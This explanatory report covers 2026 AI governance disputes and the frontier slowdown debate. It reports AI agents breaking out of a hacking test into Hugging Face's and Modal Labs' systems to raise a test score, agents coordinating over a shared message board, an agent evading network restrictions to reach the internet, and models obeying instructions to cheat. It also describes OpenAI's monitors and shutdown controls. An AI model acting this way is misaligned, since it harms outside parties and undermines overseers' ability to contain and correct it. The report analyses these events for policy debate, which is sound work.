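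The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had ample support for its view of the risk.

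On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the law required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse judged from the court's track record that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

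The full court will decide how the department may treat a supplier, not whether Anthropic's limits are wise. The limits were fairly specific, though "mass surveillance" would need a definition. They failed because the department refused to adopt them and could get models from OpenAI. The penalty fell on the company that insisted on the limits, unlike in the lawyers' cases, where it fell on people who had broken a rule.

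### When a human makes the final decision

A ban on fully autonomous weapons reflects the more widely accepted norm that a human must make the final decision to use force. The norm doesn't specify what the human has to do before deciding.

Suppose an AI system proposes 300 targets a day to three officers, who each work ten hours. They can spend six minutes on each target. If a proper check takes two hours, they can check only 15 targets a day. The officers would follow the norm that a human makes the final decision whether they approved all 300 targets or approved only 15 after a full check.

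An American strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, shows why such rules matter, although important facts are still missing. The missiles hit on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven, a military targeting system that uses AI, had recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites both reports.

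*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays what officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg, but its headline overstates their account. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, alongside flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and old satellite images, which can lead people to make fatal mistakes even without AI.

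Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not published them by late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, what information they saw, or whether they would have noticed the error without Maven's recommendation.

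If Petraeus is right, the military followed the norm and still hit a school. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself have prohibited the strike either. A more useful rule might set a maximum age for the images, require a second source for each target and make the reviewer record the reasons for approving it. Investigators could then check whether the reviewer had followed the rule. It would also limit how many targets the military could approve in a day, which is probably the main obstacle to adopting it.

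### Whether delegating to AI makes people less honest

Keeping a human in charge also does less good if people behave worse when a machine carries out their wishes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 people in the United States each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple computer program in one of three ways.

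| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. People cheated most when they could get the program to lie without stating the lie explicitly.

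The last figure in the table may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the most accurate one as honest. Someone choosing at random would have picked that setting about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate of honesty. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported die rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

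People now mostly instruct AI in ordinary language, so the third study had 390 people write instructions for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no evidence that people asked the AI for more of it. In a later task, participants reported earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended an AI agent to declare slightly less of their income than a human agent, on average 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

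The agents' responses differed much more than the requests they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Replacing human assistants with these models would therefore lead to much more cheating, even if nobody's intentions got worse.

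The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The sums were tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, and nobody punished cheating. These conditions are very different from choosing a military target. But the results suggest that it matters how explicitly people have to state what they want done. An officer who must write down why a building is a target may feel more responsible than one who approves an item on a list.

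### Rules built into the tool

A defender of rules for users could fairly reply that many of these rules were badly designed. "Disclose your use of AI" is vague and almost impossible to check, and "a human decides" is nearly as bad on both counts. On this view, such rules work when they are specific, someone can check compliance, and the tool itself applies them.

The best evidence comes from the same experiments, in which Köbis and colleagues gave the AI models one of three reminders before the models acted on requests to cheat. The first, based on values that AI companies profess, was that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second was that misreporting the die roll is dishonest. The third was that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. The researchers placed each reminder either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's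 request.

The outright prohibition worked best, but only when it came at the end of the request. It cut the odds that a model would comply by about 99% in the die task, and a similar prohibition cut them by about 94% in the tax task. With the die-task reduction, a model that had complied 95 times in 100 would comply about 13 times. GPT-4 responded well to all the reminders. In the die task, the other three models still usually cheated when given any reminder except the prohibition, including the appeal to fairness and integrity. As with the honesty oaths, a rule about the exact behavior worked better than a general appeal.

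Legal tools offer weaker but more practical evidence. The nonprofit Free Law Project provides free software that checks citations against court records. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis has begun to put a notice at the top of decisions that mention unverifiable cases. The notice should help stop false cases from spreading through the rulings that exposed them. If Charlotin is right about the recent fall in cases, better tools have reduced them after three years of fines did not. But nobody has separated the effects of the tools and the fines, and the fines may be one reason lawyers buy the tools.

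Automatic checks can easily find out whether a case exists, but it is harder for them to tell whether the case supports the argument. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. Specialist legal research tools also fabricate information. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found they did so at rates of 17% to 33%, although newer tools may do better.

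Training and written policies don't reliably fill that gap. In a Delaware case decided in November 2026, a lawyer learned that his brief contained nonexistent quotations and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 personally, but the court did not penalize the firm.

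A person who means to cheat won't add a prohibition to the request, so an employer or AI provider has to add it. Köbis and colleagues point out that writing one for every task would be hard on a large scale. They also suggest avoiding controls that let people claim not to know what the machine would do, and always offering the option of not delegating. That option might be popular, since 74% of participants in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

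Employers can impose such limits on their staff, and courts on lawyers. An AI company has much less power over a large customer that can buy from a rival, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

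## The 2026 call to slow the frontier, and the replies

Academics, AI skeptics and opponents of local data centers led the early campaigns to slow AI down, and no major lab agreed to the pause requested in the 2023 open letter. In the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading labs began calling for a slowdown themselves. Some critics replied that this would help China overtake the United States, while others thought nobody should trust the labs to set their own pace.

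### What changed minds

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to several disclosures by the labs. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. By then Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

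In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next systems, which may speed up progress. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speedup. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. People still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. The speedup could be much larger if AI took over the rest of the work too, and the labs believed they might be close to that.

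On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the incident that alarmed people most, in which AI agents broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. They had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

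The agents were trying to get a test score, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted to hurt anyone. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, so their behavior is a poor guide to how its public products behave. The incident matters because the agents worked together to harm outsiders when it helped with their task, and the controls at a leading lab did not contain them. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

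By early September, Pachocki believed that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He posted that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and the post had drawn 172 million views when Mok (2026) wrote *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

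That figure is a personal judgment. Researchers at these labs see evidence from unreleased models that outsiders don't, but people who already feared a catastrophe may have been more likely to join a company that talks about preventing one.

### What the employees asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later grew to 1,171. They included Amodei and Pachocki; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google; and Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

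The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and political "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down in case automated research outran people's ability to understand and control the results. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

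They turned to a government because they thought competition made it too hard for any company or country to slow down alone. A lab that slows down can't easily tell whether its rivals have done the same, since they train their models in private. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. If it is, a lab would race even if it could see its rivals slowing down, so an agreement would need penalties as well as a way to check on rivals. The situation could instead be a stag hunt, in which a reliable way to check might be enough.

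Even someone who expected never to need a slowdown could want the option and sign the request, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of support for an actual slowdown. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that labs had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

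### Amodei's argument for slowing down now

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had previously wanted the option to slow AI development, and now he wanted to use it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because they weren't capable enough, and that more capable agents that behaved no better could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

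This forecast assumes that agents' capabilities will improve faster than labs improve the agents' behavior and defenders improve security. That assumption could easily be wrong, but the forecast matters even if it is improbable. A 5% chance of $300 billion in damage is an average loss of $15 billion, and Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing.

He does not think the same argument applied in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom's advice to move quickly to a dangerous level of ability and then wait depends on the same idea. It is a good argument about research, but the signatories of the 2023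 letter also wanted time to write shared safety rules. Labs and governments could have started writing those rules without more capable models, and might have had them ready by 2026.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
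- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need help from governments, partly because some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

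Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon did too. Outsiders could seldom check earlier promises, and this step addresses that weakness. An embedded evaluator could have reported the nine-day test of GPT-4o as part of the job.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk's support was surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Hassabis said the direction was right but that "the details need working through".

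*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects statements that differ a good deal on those details. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, modeled on the organization that oversees American stockbrokers, that the industry would probably have to fund. Musk doubted that government officials could judge whether a model was fit for release, and suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two. Altman was the most direct about the safety tax, saying that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs" and would make progress slower than it could be, but that this was well worth it. None of them said how much slower progress should be.

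### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down on their own only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow further, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance.

Dan Wang, who writes about China, estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. Suppose Chinese labs keep advancing as fast as American ones would at full speed. The lead then lasts this long:

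| American pace | Time until Chinese labs catch up | Total delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of full speed | 30 to 45 months | 6 to 9 months |
| 50% of full speed | 12 to 18 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Complete stop | 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but never gains more time than the original lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so on these figures the democracies can't get it by spending their lead. They would need a larger lead or an agreement with China. (If Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models, a slower American frontier would also slow them down, and the lead would last longer than the table suggests.)

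Amodei wants an agreement with China, but he also proposes measures that he thinks would slow its progress enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while treating its progress as a threat. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, makes a similar point about Amodei's language. The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders.

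Hostile countries can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while each considered the other a threat. A country with a large lead can also risk offering more. But trying to widen that lead could be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

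Bauschard also questions how much a lead in AI models matters. AI-driven drones require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as a good model, and China may be ahead in some of these. If so, falling a few months behind on models would be less disastrous than Amodei suggests, and democracies could safely slow down for longer.

Some Chinese engineers feel the same pressure as American ones. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, expects AI to match or surpass his specialized programming work within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation that he keeps going because, if he held up DeepSeek's models, other companies would develop theirs anyway and end his career in the same way.

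### Sacks and Trump on capture and China

David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump administration, suspects the call for pacing is an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

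His suspicion makes good economic sense. A company with billions in revenue can afford tests, audits and compliance staff, but a startup or a university might not be able to. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), notes that Anthropic was also preparing to go public when it asked for common standards. Developers who publish their models' weights might suffer most, because they could never meet a rule requiring them to monitor use.

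Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California largely did in SB 53, though a startup that wants to reach the frontier would eventually be subject to the rules. Refusing Sacks's dare is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Accepting it would be better evidence of sincerity, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic did not postpone its own plans.

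Sacks and others also argue that slowing down would let adversaries with no such worries catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, since a slowdown only for show would not help China. But the argument about adversaries does not depend on anyone's motives. President Trump also opposes limits on the speed of AI development, and Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

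Recursive self-improvement makes their case stronger. If better AI speeds up the next round of research, a country that is six months behind may fall further behind each year and never catch up. Axios estimates that about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a sudden stop could also cost ordinary savers a lot of money.

Amodei replies that he agrees about China, which is why he would slow down only as far as the American lead allows. So he and Trump disagree only about whether the United States can spare any of its lead, and whether racing ahead with systems that nobody can reliably control would make the country stronger. An American company that loses control of its agents could damage American networks long before China does.

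The administration's position changed somewhat. In October, Bessent said that labs had to take responsibility for their own risks and that the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would not slow AI development, but it would give the two countries some practice in telling each other about failures.

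### Huang and Zuckerberg on market incentives

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. He says a company should pause to fix a product it finds unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He considers the choice between speed and safety a false one and wants no new laws. Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies would need less urgently in a slowdown, but his claim has some support. RLHF made models both safer and easier to sell, and many safeguards cost little.

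Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, develops the same idea. He argues that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models because people don't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that labs face significant liability if a model causes harm. He also says that Meta delayed the release of its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without first asking its competitors to do the same. This is a fair criticism of companies that call for coordination, because a lab can use the lack of an agreement as an excuse for not doing what it could do alone.

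However, the theory that customers will keep labs careful fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. OpenAI had not released the agents as a product, so no customer could have rejected them, and the victims were outside companies. A customer may also be happy with an agent that harms somebody else. A thief, for example, wants an agent that does exactly what the thief asks. Liability gives outsiders some protection, but not against a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

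Meta's delay of Muse is evidence about releases, not the pace of research. Zuckerberg also says that most of Meta's computing power goes to serving people rather than to a race for self-improving AI. But his chief scientist signed the employees' request for tools to slow such a race.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Amodei, at a conference where Huang also spoke, urged companies not to treat the incident as one competitor's mistake. Amodei had written in his essay that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, several companies have failed to control their agents despite having strong commercial reasons to do so.

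### LeCun and earlier false alarms

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, recalled that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, initially held back the largest version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it. GPT-2 now looks very weak. LeCun had laughed at the decision then, and he said people should laugh at the same warnings now. He doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, and worries that talk of safety will become a reason to restrict open models and competition.

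A record of false alarms is a good reason to give less weight to the next one. OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2 because of what people might do with a new kind of tool, and the feared harm did not arrive. But Amodei has not called for a slowdown at every opportunity, since he thought one made little sense in 2023. His new argument is also based partly on something agents have already done. LeCun's objection is stronger against the forecast of a botnet within a year, because no such event supports it.

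Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wants companies to offer the most advanced AI to everyone cheaply and openly, because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. This concern would remain even if the danger were real, since rules that let only a few inspected companies build the best models could reduce accidents and still leave those companies with too much power.

### Karpf on who should set the pace

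Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei is sincere and that competition could make AI's harms worse, but he disagrees with Amodei about who should act. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He adds that a person as worried as Amodei says he is might have delayed the sale of shares.

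Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another difficulty. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned $80,000 would have a strong reason to stay friendly with the company and later apply for a job there. If the company paid evaluators the same salaries as its own staff, they would depend on it directly. Karpf thinks the relationship would probably resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in 2001.

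This objection is convincing for evaluators whom a company can dismiss at will. It is weaker against the proposal itself, because Amodei also asks governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Evaluators without legal power could still do some good, since an outsider who sees a company break a promise can resign and say so. A company that expels its evaluators also warns the public, but the warning helps only if somebody can act on it.

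Agreements between competitors to improve their products more slowly raise a related problem, because they may make the world safer or may spare the companies the expense of competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators, but he too says that a handful of organizations must not control the process.

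### Sanders and the case for a full stop

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. For people who share Hubinger's estimate, slowing down somewhat can seem an absurdly small response to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Coxon said that neither lab was acting responsibly, which is a more serious charge than moving a little too fast. A stop is also easier to define than a slower pace. An inspector can check whether a company has trained a model above a certain size, but nobody has agreed on how fast progress would otherwise be, so it is hard to tell whether a company has slowed down.

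The earlier comparison of lives lost and saved gives a rough idea of how long a stop could be worthwhile. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is an average loss of 800 million lives. If safe AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a stop that removed the whole risk would be worth about 13 years of waiting. A longer stop would be worthwhile if AI would prevent only some of those deaths. People could also keep using existing models in the meantime. Amodei said that companies were getting only 5% or 10% of the possible value from today's technology, so most of that value could still be gained during a freeze.

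But those 13 years depend on a stop that removes the danger. Wang estimates that a stop binding only American companies would use up their lead within six to nine months, and it might leave less careful developers in front. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China. Supporters of a ban could answer that the most powerful country has to propose such a pause before anyone can agree to it. They would still need to say what researchers must achieve before development resumes, or the ban would only postpone the same risk.

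### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan shift the argument away from the frontier in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They observe a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and more open-ended ones. They think people and organizations will determine how soon AI changes the world, because they have to reorganize their work before a better model makes much difference. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider the most neglected defense to be resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

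Resilience has the great advantage of not requiring rivals to cooperate. A hospital that has backed up its records and practiced working without its computers can recover from an attack whether the model behind it is American, Chinese or openly published. If the benefits of AI are held up mainly by how slowly organizations adopt it, slowing the frontier by a few months would delay few of them, and pacing would sacrifice less than its opponents suppose.

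Slow adoption offers less protection against harms that don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without the company having to adopt them. Resilience also takes time to build, and software maintainers can repair only a limited number of flaws in a month. Altman used this as a reason for pacing when he said that society might need time to "harden" against new abilities. A government could therefore want both pacing and resilience, and would need to put more into resilience if it thought pacing was likely to fail.

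### Facts, values and trust

Some of these disagreements are about facts, so evidence could narrow them. Huang and Amodei disagree about whether commercial incentives are enough to make labs control their agents. Further incidents at careful companies would count against Huang, and several years of more capable agents without any would count against Amodei. Amodei said that agents might be able to take over the internet between March and September 2027, but this forecast will be hard to judge fairly. If labs slow down and nothing happens, one side will credit the slowdown and the other will say it was unnecessary. The size of the American lead is easier to estimate, although Bauschard is right that people first have to agree on what they are measuring.

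People who agreed on all of this could still want different policies because their values differ. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than an AI catastrophe might accept a risk that Sanders would find outrageous. A patient who hopes AI will find a cure has more to lose from waiting than a healthy person of the same age. LeCun and Liu value open access highly and may accept more misuse in return. Even if Amodei chose the right pace, people who share Karpf's objection could reasonably say that an elected government should have made the choice.

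Distrust may be the greatest practical obstacle, because it can stop people from agreeing on a plan they would all prefer to a race. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says but doesn't expect his company to put safety ahead of money. Sacks doubts that the labs are sincere. Liu distrusts Anthropic, and Amodei distrusts the Chinese government. None of them can prove the others' intentions, but inspectors can find out what a company or country does. Embedded evaluators could make part of this dispute about facts rather than trust, provided they can publish their findings and the company can't dismiss them for it.

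## OpenAI's pauses in 2026, and whether progress slowed

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026. In September, Altman said that safety work would make progress slower than it could be, and later that month the company paused some training again. The two pauses are the most direct evidence so far of how much safety work delays frontier research, although nearly all of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Together they probably delayed the company by a few weeks at most, too little to show up in the usual measures of AI progress.

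### The first pause, announced on August 18

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its unreleased model Astra had a critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two weeks, and the disruption lasted longer than that. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that lets models run code during training on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold,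 and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and product work. Safety and alignment research also needed the new systems, so the restrictions delayed some of it, though OpenAI moved that work first.

Meanwhile, OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from each other, and expanded its monitoring, which before the attack had concentrated on the jobs it considered most dangerous. Under the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

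OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only specific figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing that is. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is not much for a company of OpenAI's size.

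The best data on the slowdown cover the week after August 7, when OpenAI restricted Astra to its most secure systems. The number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs. If OpenAI had 1,000 GPUs on this work, about 255 were on Astra-class models and 745 on others. The restrictions cut Astra-class use to 104 GPUs, but researchers raised their use of GPUs for other models to 873, so the total fell by only about 2%, to 977. A rule that restricts one dangerous model may therefore barely reduce a company's research, because its researchers can use the same computers for other work.

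They may have lost more than 2% of their progress, because the other projects were presumably less valuable, or researchers would have given them those GPUs before. The comparison also begins after the sharp fall in July, so it leaves out the worst of the disruption. OpenAI reports more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But researchers also had more computing power and better AI agents than before, and might have run even more experiments without the restrictions.

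### The second pause, September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The incident disproved one of the main assumptions in OpenAI's safety case for the run, that the model could not access the live internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports, quoting the company, that OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

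OpenAI announced the wider halt on September 25 and resumed training on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* puts the pause at 11 days, but the wider halt may have been shorter because it began some time after the first run stopped. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links the pause to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. However, OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the September 20 incident.

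ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"). The restriction on tool use could still have slowed research in general. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. If the halt covered the agents that staff used for programming, they would have had to switch to weaker models for a week or so. (The 3.1 measures how long agents ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as research output, which it doesn't measure.)

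OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run and planned to begin a new one with more training against this kind of behavior. The time lost therefore depends on how far the old run had progressed. If it had already lasted three weeks and OpenAI had to repeat all of it, repeating the work would have taken longer than the pause.

OpenAI resumed training in offline environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development") describes the controls in place by November. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the job automatically, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. During the pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing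 any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working toward full safety cases. The company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again.

### What 25 days are worth

The two pauses add up to 25 days. One way to estimate what that means for AI progress is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The index, made by the research group Epoch AI, estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

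At that pace, 25 days are worth 14 × 25/365, or about one point. The loss would be smaller if only part of the work stopped and larger if progress had sped up:

| Share of frontier work that stopped for 25 days | Points lost at 14 a year | Points lost at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Half of it | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A tenth of it | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The faster pace is plausible. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, held the record of 169 until November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which reached 174. That is five points in a little over two months, or about 28 a year. But two models from different companies can't establish a trend.

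Some work also stopped for longer than 25 days. The largest reinforcement learning run was on hold on August 18, four weeks after OpenAI first shut down its training service. If that run lost 40 days in total, 29 in the summer and 11 in September, and progress depended entirely on it, OpenAI would have lost about a point and a half at a rate of 14 points a year.

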